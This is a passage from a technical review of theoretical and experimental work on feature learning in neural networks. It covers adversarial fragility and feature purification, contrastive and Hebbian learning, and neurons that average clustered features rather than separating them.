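An attacker can use a much smaller perturbation because many neurons fire at once. Suppose that 25 neurons are active, one for each present feature, and that a perturbation of length 0.16 changes every feature by 0.0016. The mixture moves each active neuron's weighted input by 0.04, so together the neurons move the output by 1. Without mixtures, the same perturbation would move the output by only 25 × 0.0016 = 0.04.

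However, 0.16 is only slightly less than the 0.2 that would defeat even the ideal thresholded classifier. In general, an attack on the mixtures needs a length of about √d/k², and an attack on the present features needs about 1/√k. The first is shorter only if k exceeds the cube root of d, which is about 21.5 here. This is why Allen-Zhu and Li's proof that adversarial training helps applies only from k = d^0.3334. Its range ends at k = d^0.3999, which is just under 40 for this d. The gap is clearer at k = 39, where an attack on the mixtures needs a length of about 0.07 and an attack on the present features needs about 0.16.

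These estimates leave out constants and slowly growing factors. For k = d^0.36, the ratio between the two lengths grows only as d^0.04, which is about 3 for a trillion features. The theorem's sharp contrast between fragile and robust networks therefore holds only in the limit of very large d, and the mechanism alone doesn't imply a large difference in a network of ordinary size.

### From near-zero to near-perfect robust accuracy

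In that limit, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a network trained in the ordinary way classifies almost all unaltered inputs correctly but has robust accuracy close to zero. A single method, adding a small multiple of −y Mw* to the input, is enough to make the network misclassify. The result holds even with unlimited training examples, and longer training would not help either.

The recipe uses the feature directions and the label's coefficients, but not the network's random initial weights. In two networks with different initial weights, different neurons will learn the same feature, but both networks will accumulate a mixture along Mw*. The same perturbation therefore fools both. Allen-Zhu and Li offer this as an explanation of why adversarial inputs made for one real network often fool another trained separately.

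Adversarial training can repair the network. At each step, an attack algorithm alters every training input to mislead the current network, and gradient descent trains on the altered inputs with their original labels. The mixtures barely affect the output on clean inputs, so ordinary training does little to remove them. On the altered inputs, they push the output towards the wrong label, so gradient descent shrinks them to reduce the error.

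Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, started from an ordinarily trained network, reaches near-perfect robust accuracy after roughly k²/η further steps. The original training takes about d/η steps. Summed over all neurons, the squared change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. They call this process feature purification because it cleans a small part of each existing feature without adding or removing any.

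How much protection this gives depends on the attack used in training. With the fast gradient method, which takes one step in the direction that most lowers the correct answer's score, the network becomes robust to every perturbation up to the same length, slightly below 1/√k. With a weaker attack, the theorem guarantees robustness only to that attack, and part of the mixtures may remain.

The repair depends on hidden neurons that have learned features. In the neural tangent kernel regime, where each neuron keeps its random direction, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no choice of the remaining coefficients gives useful robust accuracy. Their result covers networks whose width is at most a fixed power of d, and it holds even for noiseless, linearly separable inputs. If an attacker may change each entry of the input by 1/k^100, the error rate is at least about one half, no better than guessing.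 An adversarially trained network with learned features withstands changes of about 1/k^1.76 per entry. Intuitively, a neuron with a random direction mixes all the features, so its threshold can't filter out small amounts of each one separately.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li also tested ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked a ResNet-34 in four ways. Two attacks could change every colour value by up to 4/255 or 8/255, where 1 is the full range. The other two limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.5 or 1 and added random noise to the image. The table gives robust accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

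| Attack limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training from random weights | Adversarial training from ordinarily trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per colour value | 0.0% (93.9%) | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| 8/255 per colour value | 0.0% (93.9%) | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| Length 0.5 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| Length 1 | 0.0% (93.9%) | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

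The starting point made little difference, which supports the decision to begin the proof from an ordinarily trained network. But the repair was much less complete than in the theorem. Adversarial training against perturbations of length 1 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.9 to 64.3 per cent, a drop that the theorem doesn't predict. In the sparse coding model, adversarial training keeps nearly all of the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

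To see how much the neurons changed, Allen-Zhu and Li examined one layer at a time. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), froze the layers below the chosen one, and gave that layer and those above it new random weights. They then trained these upper layers normally for 50 epochs and adversarially after that. Normal training reduced robust accuracy to zero, even though the frozen lower layers came from a robust network.

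For most neurons, the correlation between the weights before and after the last stage was at least about 0.8, far above their correlation with the random initial weights. Ordinary training had therefore already produced most of what the robust network used. But a correlation of 0.8 still leaves 36 per cent of a neuron's squared length outside its old direction, compared with 6 per cent in the worked example. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the last stage once its accuracy matched that of the first, because neurons can drift or even swap places if training continues. Stopping then makes the measured change smaller than it might otherwise be.

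They also looked for signs of dense mixtures. They rebuilt 100 images from the first-layer weights of several networks, using as few neurons as possible, and needed fewer neurons with adversarially trained weights than with ordinary ones. Perturbations that fooled the ordinary networks were harder to rebuild from a few robust neurons than those that fooled the robust networks. This is consistent with the ordinary networks' perturbations being spread over many features. It doesn't show that the perturbations follow Mw*, which is unknown for photographs.

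### Robust accuracy since 2020

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably but remains well below ordinary accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the 98 models from 2018 to 2024 that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The most robust model, a large network, reached 75.28 per cent robust accuracy and 93.6 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. The averages were 53.4 and 87.5 per cent.

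RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is generally harder to withstand than the seven-step attack of 2020, so the 45.7 per cent in the table would probably be lower on the leaderboard. Among smaller networks, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45 per cent under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast adversarial training method.

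Robust models also remain less accurate on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. We would have little reason to expect such a loss if adversarial training only removed mixtures that clean images barely activate.

### Does superposition explain the fragility instead?

*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the dense-mixture account to connect adversarial and clean training, but describes k as the number of image classes instead of the number of features active in an input. Other researchers have investigated superposition as a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. Overlapping features interfere with one another, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many others.

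Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they trained sparse autoencoders on those networks' activity. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activity more accurately than the other networks'. A strong attack raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last layer from 126 to 351.

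The ImageNet results fit both explanations. Removing dense mixtures should also make a network's activity easier to describe with a few features, and a perturbation spread over all features should also activate many of them.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to identify which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were groups, the network represented the groups in perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This seems at first to count against dense mixtures, which arise even when all features are perpendicular.

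The two results use different definitions of a successful attack. Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the correct label from the altered input and counted an attack only if that label had stayed the same. The perturbation in the worked example would not count under this rule, because lowering each of 10,000 features by 0.0016 lowers the sum that defines the label by 16, so the recomputed label would flip too. Allen-Zhu and Li keep the original label, because in their model a feature of strength 0.0016 is noise.

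The explanations also differ on when attacks should transfer. With dense mixtures, attacks transfer even if the features occur independently, because the label determines the shared direction. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks with superposition, 5 per cent of attacks transferred when the input features were independent, and 98 per cent when correlations between the features led separately trained networks to nearly the same arrangement.

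They say superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary, and their results with image classifiers allow for other causes. On CIFAR-10, they compared the overlap between the network's ten class directions with how attacks affected the classes. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) challenges feature purification more directly. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training shouldn't remove features at all. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and a thirtyfold difference in scale between the two groups. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

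The size of the attack can explain the difference. Elimadi allowed perturbations of 10 per cent of the average input length, or about 1 at the highest sparsity level, while the strength of a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or imitate any weak feature. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the perturbation is always smaller than the weakest feature present, so every feature remains usable once the mixtures are gone.

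## Learning without labels: contrastive training and Hebbian rules

In Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier, the label determines the direction in which each feature weight grows and also causes the dense mixture. But neurons can specialise without labels, as Wen and Li proved in 2021 for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same input among many other inputs. The outcome depends on how the copies differ. If they are identical, the network can reach a low loss while learning almost nothing about the features.

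### Sparse features in much larger noise

The inputs again have the form x = Mz + noise, but each z_j is now −1, 0 or 1. Features occur independently, each with a probability of about ln ln d / d. An input has many more coordinates than there are features, and Gaussian noise affects every coordinate equally.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and 100 million coordinates, and that the theory's unspecified constants all equal 1. An input then contains about 2.2 features on average, so the signal has length about 1.5 and the noise about 170. But as in the classifier, the noise is small along any single feature direction. It contributes about 0.017, compared with 1 from a feature that is present.

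The network is a single row of m mirrored neurons, and its output is the list of their values. The similarity S of two inputs is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of their two values. For two copies x and x′ of one input, the loss is

−τ ln [e^(S(x, x′)/τ) / (e^(S(x, x′)/τ) + Σ_s e^(S(x, x_s)/τ))],

where the x_s are other inputs and τ is a fixed scale called the temperature. The loss is small when x is much more similar to its own copy than to any other input.

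Wen and Li make the two copies by flipping a coin for each coordinate. The first copy keeps the coordinates that come up heads, and the second keeps the rest. Each copy doubles the coordinates it keeps and sets the others to zero. This procedure, RandomMask, is a simplified version of the random cropping that practitioners apply to photographs.

### Why the copies must differ

At the start of training, all outputs are close to zero and the effects of the other inputs average out. Neuron i's weight on feature j then changes at each step by about

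η × average of [h_i(second copy) × F_i(first copy) × ⟨first copy, M_j⟩],

where F_i again indicates whether the neuron fires. The neuron's own output on the second copy has taken the place of the label. The same formula applies to directions that contain only noise, so a direction grows if its contributions to the two copies are correlated.

A four-coordinate example shows how masking changes these correlations. Let the feature direction be (½, ½, ½, ½), and let the first copy keep coordinates 1 and 3 and the second keep 2 and 4. If the feature is present with strength 1, it contributes exactly 1 to each copy's measurement along this direction. The noise adds n_1 + n_3 to the first measurement and n_2 + n_4 to the second. These sums are independent, so their product averages zero. Without masks, both measurements would contain the same noise, (n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4)/2, and the product of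 the noise terms would have a positive average.

Wen and Li call this effect feature decoupling. It requires each feature to be spread over many coordinates, which they assume. A feature confined to one coordinate would appear in only one of the two copies, and its weight would grow no more than a noise weight.

Without masks, the noise drives growth in every direction. Its variance in each direction is of order √(ln d)/d, which is larger than the average of z_j², which is of order ln ln d / d. Feature and noise directions therefore grow at nearly the same rate, and in the example there are about 10,000 times as many noise directions. Wen and Li prove that the training loss still approaches zero, because the noise in each input is almost unique and reliably identifies its copy. But the network's output for an input is almost the same, up to scale, as its output for the noise alone. A linear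 model trained on these outputs can't predict labels that depend on the features, however many labelled examples it has.

The two growth rates converge very slowly as d increases. With the numbers above, the variance along a feature direction is still about 1.7 times that along a noise direction, so a network of this size might learn something about the features even without masks.

### From equal growth to singleton neurons

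With masks, training has three phases. In the first, all thresholds are zero and every feature weight grows at the same relative rate, the average of z_j², so the ratios between them stay fixed. The noise weights hardly change. In the example, the features initially account for 0.01 per cent of a neuron's squared length, and they account for half of it once their weights have grown a hundredfold.

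Wen and Li then set each neuron's threshold to √(2 ln d / d) times the length of its weight vector. If that vector lies almost entirely along the features, the threshold is about 4.3 times a typical feature weight for d = 10,000. As in the classifier, a lucky neuron has one feature weight above the cut-off and the rest below it. The sign of that weight no longer matters, because a negative weight produces a negative output on the second copy and so becomes more negative. In the earlier count with 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, dropping the sign condition would raise the share of features with a lucky neuron from 56 to about 81 per cent.

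In the second phase, the thresholds rise by a factor of at least 1 + η/d per step. Lucky weights grow at a relative rate of order η ln ln d / d, while weights below the threshold grow much more slowly than η/d. Lucky weights therefore move further above the threshold and the others fall further below it.

In a network of ordinary size, a weight must start fairly far above the threshold to stay ahead of it. When its feature appears, a neuron outputs only the excess of its weight over the threshold, so a weight 10 per cent above the threshold grows at only one eleventh of the full rate. For d = 10,000, with constants of 1, the full rate is about 2.2 times the threshold's minimum rate, so a weight would need to start at about 1.8 times the threshold. This difficulty doesn't arise in the proof because ln ln d exceeds any constant when d is large enough, but a real network would need a slower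 threshold schedule.

Wen and Li leave open how a network would learn its own thresholds, but they report that in experiments on synthetic data, thresholds fell when they used no augmentation, the general term for altering the copies.

In the last phase, the network can tell matching copies from other inputs, and comparisons with other inputs that contain the same feature cancel further growth. The theorem describes the result for m = d^1.01 neurons:

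- Every neuron's feature set N_i contains at most a constant number of features.
- Every feature j has at least a constant number of singleton neurons, with N_i = {j}.
- At most o(m/d) neurons, a vanishing fraction of m/d, include any given feature.

Summing the last bound over all d features gives o(m), so almost all neurons end up with an empty feature set, as in the classifier. These counts are again meaningful only in the limit, since m/d is about 1.1 for d = 10,000.

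A singleton neuron's weights outside its one feature make up a vanishing share of its weight vector's length. Training also uses no labels, which could push every neuron towards the same mixture of features. With about d^1.001 labelled examples, a linear model trained on the network's outputs can learn to predict labels that depend on the features.

Wen and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs fit this account, though, like Allen-Zhu and Li's, they can't identify singleton neurons. Without augmentation, the learned features looked meaningless and the network's outputs did not form separate clusters. With cropping alone, the neurons still contained mixtures of colours. When Wen and Li also distorted the colours, AlexNet's neurons fired on fewer images and the edge features became clearer.

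### When some features are rarer than others

All features are equally common in that theorem. In 2026, Liao and colleagues allowed the frequencies to differ and placed a single attention layer before the mirrored neurons. Each input is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a sparse combination of features plus noise. The two inputs in a matching pair have the same features and signs but independent noise, so they need no masks. The theorems track only the hidden neurons' weights. The attention weights stay fixed throughout in an earlier workshop version, *On the Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Feature Distributions*, by Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2025).

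In the first phase, each feature weight grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. If one feature is half as common as another, its weights grow tenfold in the time the other's grow a hundredfold. A neuron that starts with a weight of 4.5 on the rare feature and 1 on the common one then has weights of 45 and 100, so the common feature has overtaken the rare one. If the frequencies had been equal, the rare feature's initial lead would have decided the outcome.

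Let r be the frequency of the rarest feature divided by that of the most common one. Liao and colleagues describe three effects of a low r:

- The scale of a neuron's weight on a feature it has learned is proportional to the feature's frequency.
- A neuron's feature set may contain up to about d^(1−r²) features.
- The guaranteed number of singleton neurons per feature falls to about m · d^(−1/r²).

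For r = ½ and d = 10,000, a neuron may mix about 1,000 features, and the theorem guarantees only one singleton neuron per feature for every 10^16 neurons in the network. These are worst-case bounds, so typical neurons may mix fewer features.

The guarantee of singleton neurons is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a lucky neuron that it relies on. For r = ½, a lucky neuron's initial weights on all other features must be below about 2.1 standard deviations. About 320 of 10,000 random weights will exceed that level, so practically no neuron would qualify. The growth rates don't depend on this definition, and they are enough to explain why common features have an advantage.

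The experiments show the same advantage on a small scale. Liao and colleagues trained 24 neurons on five common and four rare features in a 500-dimensional space, then measured the share of each neuron's squared length along each feature. The seven neurons they name as lucky together cover all five common features and none of the rare ones. The rare features appear in their examples of mixed neurons, such as one with shares of 0.13 and 0.18 on two common features and 0.15 on a rare one.

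Even the lucky neurons were far from pure. One of them had a share of about 0.3 on its feature, which is 150 times what a random direction would have, but it was still about 57 degrees away from the feature's direction. The workshop version lists the shares for 13 of 30 neurons. A common feature had the largest share, or tied for it, in 12 of those 13. In five neurons, the largest share was more than twice the next largest, and it was always the share of a common feature.

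A network may learn rare features better if training temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, which are mostly the ones that have learned rare features. Without them, the network has a higher loss on inputs that contain those features, which increases the updates to the weights on those features. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights on the rarest feature can then reach the same scale as those on common features, if training switches off only neurons for that rarest feature.

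They tested the method on photograph collections in which some classes were much rarer than others. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundredfold imbalance, accuracy rose from 74.2 to 81.3 per cent, but the gap between the most common and the rarest classes barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.6 percentage points. On a similarly imbalanced CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 47.1 to 54.9 per cent and the gap narrowed from 7.1 to 4.4 points. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the method also helps for reasons unrelated to rare features.

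### A single Hebbian neuron

A Hebbian rule strengthens a weight when its input and the neuron's output are large at the same time. The early contrastive update has this form, except that the output comes from the other copy. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, studied the rule in a single neuron with a threshold of 2. After each input, the neuron's weights change in proportion to

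x · max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − 2),

and the rule then rescales them to a total length of 1. The feature strengths are usually small and occasionally large. The inputs are whitened, which means that they have the same variance in every direction. Without a threshold, the average update would multiply all weights by the same factor, and rescaling would undo it. As in the first phase of contrastive training, no feature would win.

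With the threshold, the rule climbs a surface whose height depends on the direction of the weight vector. For d features and d inputs, the highest points are the 2d directions that lie along a feature, with either sign. The lowest are the 2^d directions in which all the weights have the same size. Saddle points lie in between, where some weights have equal size and the rest are zero. From a saddle point, making the equal weights unequal leads uphill, and adding another feature leads downhill. Brito inverts the surface and so calls the features minima and the equal-size points maxima.

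With three features, there are 6 optima, 8 fully mixed points and 12 saddle points. With ten features, there are 20 optima, 1,024 fully mixed points and 58,004 saddle points. The optima for this rule are singleton neurons, but the surface has far more points where the neuron is mixed and the gradient is zero.

The saddle points also mark the borders between features. A neuron with equal weights on two features is balanced between them, and a slightly larger weight on one moves it toward that feature. If all the features have the same distribution, the average update can't change which weight is largest. Brito therefore assumes that the neuron learns the feature closest to its initial direction.

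Sampling noise makes this less certain. According to Brito's equations, when the step size is chosen for maximum speed, noise shifts each weight by roughly its typical initial size in the time the leading weight takes to double. With 10,000 features, the gap between the two largest initial weights is about a quarter of that size, so the initial weights favour a feature but don't determine which one the neuron learns. Smaller steps would reduce the noise but slow learning.

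Learning is slow because the surface is almost flat where the neuron starts. With n inputs and d features, the initial overlap with the closest feature, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is about

q_0 = √(2 ln d / n).

With as many features as inputs, this overlap is about 0.30 for n = 100 and 0.043 for n = 10,000. If the feature strengths are symmetric around zero, the average push towards the feature is proportional to the cube of the overlap, so it is about 350 times weaker for n = 10,000. If the strengths are asymmetric, the push is proportional to the square of the overlap.

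Random variation in all n weights also limits the step size. At the best step size, progress per step is proportional to the square of the push divided by n times the overlap. In the symmetric case, the learning time is therefore proportional to

n × ∫ q^(−5) dq, taken from q_0 upwards,

which grows as n³/(ln d)². In the asymmetric case, it grows as n²/ln d. Increasing the number of inputs and features from 100 to 10,000 would lengthen training by a factor of 250,000 in the symmetric case and 5,000 in the asymmetric one. Most of this time passes near the start. In the symmetric case, about 94 per cent of it has gone by when the overlap has merely doubled. Brito's simulations matched the predicted learning time for asymmetric features and the cubic law for the push with symmetric ones.

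A more rigorous result supports the cubic time. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) showed that when whitened inputs have a single hidden non-Gaussian direction, gradient descent on one new sample at a time needs about n³ samples to find it, up to logarithmic factors. FastICA, a standard algorithm for this task, needs about n⁴. Smoothing the objective can reduce the number for gradient descent to about n², but only if the objective suits the data. Because there is only one direction to find, the result covers how long the search takes but not which of several features training would find.

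Contrastive training avoids this slow start because matching copies reveal the features through ordinary correlations, which whitening removes from the Hebbian neuron's inputs. The first two phases of training in Wen and Li's proof take only about d ln d / (η ln ln d) steps, but each step averages over a number of inputs that grows as a power of d, so the step count can't be compared directly with a count of single samples.

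Real images may also be easier to learn from than these models. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on small patches of ImageNet photographs and found that about 2n² samples were enough for it to make progress, far fewer than n⁴. They attribute this partly to the strongly non-Gaussian structure of images. In three deep image classifiers, the first-layer responses became sharply less Gaussian between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and edge-detecting filters emerged in AlexNet over the same period.

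## Clustered inputs: neurons that average features instead of separating them

Training can also produce neurons that combine several features instead of singleton neurons. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that when the inputs form separate clusters, gradient descent can give every hidden neuron nearly equal weight on all the features of one class. In that case, training doesn't produce a network with one neuron per feature, even though such a network would solve the same task and be much harder to fool.

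### Clusters in two classes

Each input contains exactly one feature:

x = μ_j + noise,

where μ_j is the centre of one of k equally likely clusters. In this section, d is the number of entries in an input and k is the number of clusters, each of which counts as one feature. The centres are perpendicular and have length √d. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every entry, so it is about as long as the centre. Some clusters form the positive class and the others, roughly as many, form the negative class. The network sees only the class label.

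The running example has d = 10,000 and k = 16, with eight clusters in each class. Each centre has length 100, and so does the noise, but along any one centre's direction the noise has a typical size of only 1.

Half of the neurons have a fixed output weight of +a, and the other half have −a. The hidden weights and thresholds start very close to zero, and each training step adjusts them using the whole training set.

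### How a neuron ends up with an average

Take a neuron with a positive output weight. At each step, its weight on a positive cluster j, ⟨w_i, μ_j⟩, grows by about

η · a · d × average of [e(x) · F_i(x) · c_j(x)],

where e(x) is the error signal, F_i(x) is 1 if the neuron fires, and c_j(x) is 1 if x comes from cluster j. The average runs over all training inputs. For a negative cluster, the change has the same form with a minus sign.

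At the start, the neuron points in a random direction. Noise in an input can push the neuron's weighted input to either side of zero, so the neuron fires on some inputs from every cluster. The first training step therefore raises its weight on every positive cluster and lowers it on every negative one. This step is much larger than the initial weights. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, with ten clusters, it adds about 0.015 to the weight on a typical positive cluster, while the initial weighted inputs have a typical size of 0.0008. From then on, the neuron fires on every training input of its own class and responds very little to the other class.

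Now F_i(x) is 1 throughout the class, so the push towards a cluster no longer depends on how much weight the neuron has on it. All the weights grow by equal amounts, which almost erases any early relative lead. If two weights start at 0.002 and 0.001 and both gain 1, the first goes from twice the second to only 0.1 per cent larger. Exponential growth at equal rates would have preserved the twofold lead, and the cubic law described earlier would have widened it.

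Later in training, the error signals keep differences between clusters small. Suppose the network's output is 2.0 for one positive cluster and 1.8 for another. The error signals are then about 0.119 and 0.142. The second cluster's signal is 19 per cent larger, so its output catches up. Li and colleagues prove that this effect keeps the outputs for different training inputs nearly balanced.

The theorem says that every positive neuron ends up close to the same multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and every negative neuron close to that multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The multiple grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. In the running example, each neuron's feature set contains eight features, and coverage is zero. This settled, for a network with fixed output weights, a conjecture from Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*

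The thresholds have almost no effect. Whenever a neuron fires on an input from its own class, gradient descent lowers its threshold slightly. In the running example, the update formulas make this change less than a thousandth of the growth in the neuron's weight on each cluster. More training examples don't help either, since the theorem already assumes at least about k^7 of them. It also assumes that d is at least of order k^10, which is about a trillion for 16 clusters, so the running example illustrates the mechanism but is far from meeting the proof's assumptions.

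### The cost in robustness

Let the content of cluster j in an input be ⟨μ_j, x⟩/d. This is about 1 for the input's own cluster and about 0 for the others. An averaging network adds up the contents of the positive and negative clusters separately, then compares the two totals.

For a positive input in the running example, the totals are 1 and 0. An attacker can bring both to 0.5 by lowering the content of each positive cluster by 1/16 and raising that of each negative cluster by the same amount. This perturbation has length 100 × √16 / 16 = 25, or √(d/k), and a slightly longer one flips the answer. The random noise in the input is four times as long but changes each total by only about 0.03. The attack combines every feature with the sign of its class, like the attack on the dense mixtures in Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier.

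Now suppose each cluster has its own neuron, which fires only if that cluster's content exceeds 0.5. The same attack lowers the true cluster's content to 0.94 and raises the negative clusters' contents to 0.06, so their neurons do not fire. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the true cluster's content to 0.5 and raise that of a cluster of the other class to 0.5. This takes a perturbation of length 100 × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 71.

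Li and colleagues compare order √(d/k) with order √d, which are 25 and 100 here, up to constants. The exact limit is about 71. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that no classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of length √(d/2), which is half the distance between two centres. Averaging therefore reduces the perturbation length a network can withstand by a factor of about 2.8 with 16 clusters, and the factor grows as √k.

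*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) had already shown that ReLU networks trained on such clusters become accurate but fragile. The proof is about the solutions that training approaches in the long run and doesn't identify what the neurons learn. It also doesn't require small initial weights, so a network that starts with larger weights may avoid exact averaging and still be fragile.

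### Labels for individual clusters

Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds one-feature neurons when each training input is labeled with its cluster. The network then has k outputs, each fed by its own small group of neurons, and a softmax converts the outputs into probabilities. The two-class answer is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones.

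A neuron in group j affects only output j. Raising that output reduces the loss on inputs from cluster j and increases it on all other inputs. With 16 clusters, the push towards the neuron's own centre is initially about 15 times as strong as the push away from each of the other centres. The neuron's weight on its own cluster grows, and it soon stops responding to the other clusters. Eventually every neuron is a singleton neuron, every cluster is covered, and the two-class answer withstands perturbations of order √d. These neurons have no thresholds, but the softmax has a similar effect because it suppresses outputs that are much smaller than the largest one.

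The wiring, not the initial weights, determines which neuron learns which cluster, so this is not an example of the lottery picture.

Cluster labels alone don't guarantee that neurons separate the features. Li and colleagues construct a network in which each output has a single neuron, with weight 2 on its own cluster and weight 1 on every other cluster of the same class. For an input from cluster 1, output 1 is twice as large as any other, so the network identifies the cluster and its loss is close to zero. But the network is as fragile as an averaging network, up to constants. The robust result therefore depends on gradient descent as well as on the labels.

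### Synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues tested both results on synthetic inputs with 3,072 entries and ten clusters, five in each class. They trained ten neurons on 1,000 inputs for 100 steps. With two-class labels, each neuron had nearly equal cosine similarity to the five centres of its class and lower similarity to the other five. An exact average of the five centres would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 to each. When the labels instead identified the clusters, each neuron matched one centre.

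They then varied the conditions one at a time. Averaging persisted with 50,000 training inputs, slightly overlapping centres, and centres whose lengths ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length. But it required small initial weights and small training steps.

In an experiment with 100 neurons, adversarial training pushed the neurons partway towards separate features, though less than cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust. The best attack length tried in training was 40, close to the theoretical limit of about 39 for inputs of this size.

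For CIFAR-10, they merged the first five categories into one class and the other five into another. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer network of 30 hidden neurons, and trained only this new part. They used each category's average activity as its feature direction. Two-class labels again produced roughly equal weights on the five categories of a class, while ten-class labels produced weights concentrated on one category.

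They measured these weights for groups of three neurons, which could make separate features look mixed. But three singleton neurons could cover at most three of the five categories, so the grouping can't explain equal weights on all five. A more important limitation is that the pre-trained layers had probably already separated the ten categories, making the new neurons' inputs much more like clean clusters than photographs are.

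To measure robustness, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, whose handwritten digits they divided into odd and even. They attacked each network with perturbations of increasing length. On both datasets and on the synthetic data, networks trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task than networks trained with two. This agrees with the theory, but more detailed labels could also make deep networks more robust in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show which features their neurons learned.

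### A steeper response keeps the features apart

Detailed labels aren't the only remedy. Min and Vidal's 2024 paper proposes changing the response of each neuron to

h_i(x) = max(0, ⟨w_i, x⟩)^p / ‖w_i‖^(p−1),

where ‖w_i‖ is the length of the weight vector. With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU without a threshold. Larger values of p reduce the neuron's response to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

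Early in training, the push towards each cluster of the neuron's class is proportional to the cosine between the neuron and that centre, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with two centres, so the first is 1.5 times the second. The outcome depends on p:

- With p = 1, both pushes are equal, so the ratio between the cosines shrinks.
- With p = 2, the first push is 1.5 times the second, so the ratio stays the same.
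- With p = 3, the first push is 2.25 times the second, so the ratio grows.

In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that for any p above 2, training with only two-class labels can give every cluster its own neurons. The resulting classifier comes close to the √(d/2) limit on robustness. Each neuron learns the cluster centre in its class that was closest in angle to its initial direction, as in the lottery picture. A neuron that starts more than 90 degrees from every centre in its class stays small. With eight clusters per class, this would happen to only one random neuron in 256.

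The theorem requires every neuron to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others, and random initial weights don't satisfy this. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, a random neuron's cosines with the centres are all around 0.01 in size, so the differences between them are tiny. Min and Vidal explain that in the first phase of training, the particular training inputs influence which cluster such a neuron moves towards. Their experiments with random initial weights still produced robust classifiers, but the proof doesn't cover that first phase.

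In their earlier paper, Min and Vidal trained 2,000 neurons on ten clusters, six positive and four negative. The neurons that contributed most to the output learned only the two class averages with p = 1, but all ten cluster centres with p = 3. On MNIST digits labelled as odd or even, networks with larger p were also more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Real digits don't form perpendicular clusters, so the theory does not predict that they would.

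### One neuron and the size of the batch

In an even simpler network, whether a neuron averages or specialises depends on how many inputs each training step uses. Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient dynamics of single-neuron autoencoders on orthogonal data*, studied an autoencoder with a single neuron, which reconstructs x as

w · max(0, ⟨w, x⟩).

The training set consists of N perpendicular inputs of length one, without noise or labels, so each input is its own feature. Let c_i be the neuron's weight on input i.

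One neuron can't reproduce all N inputs, and many compromises are equally good. If w is a unit-length mixture of the inputs with nonnegative weights c_i, its squared error on input i is 1 − c_i². The squares c_i² add up to 1, so the total error is N − 1 for every such mixture, whether it is a pure feature or an even blend. The training procedure therefore determines which mixture the neuron learns.

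Full-batch training uses every input at each step. It multiplies all the positive weights by the same factor each time, so their ratios never change and the neuron remains a blend of inputs. For example, weights of 0.10 and 0.08 end up as 0.78 and 0.62. In simulations with 100-dimensional inputs, the neuron's largest correlation with any input averaged 0.61 for 20 inputs and 0.39 for 80. When Ghosh and colleagues used one input per step instead, the correlation was 1.0 in both cases.

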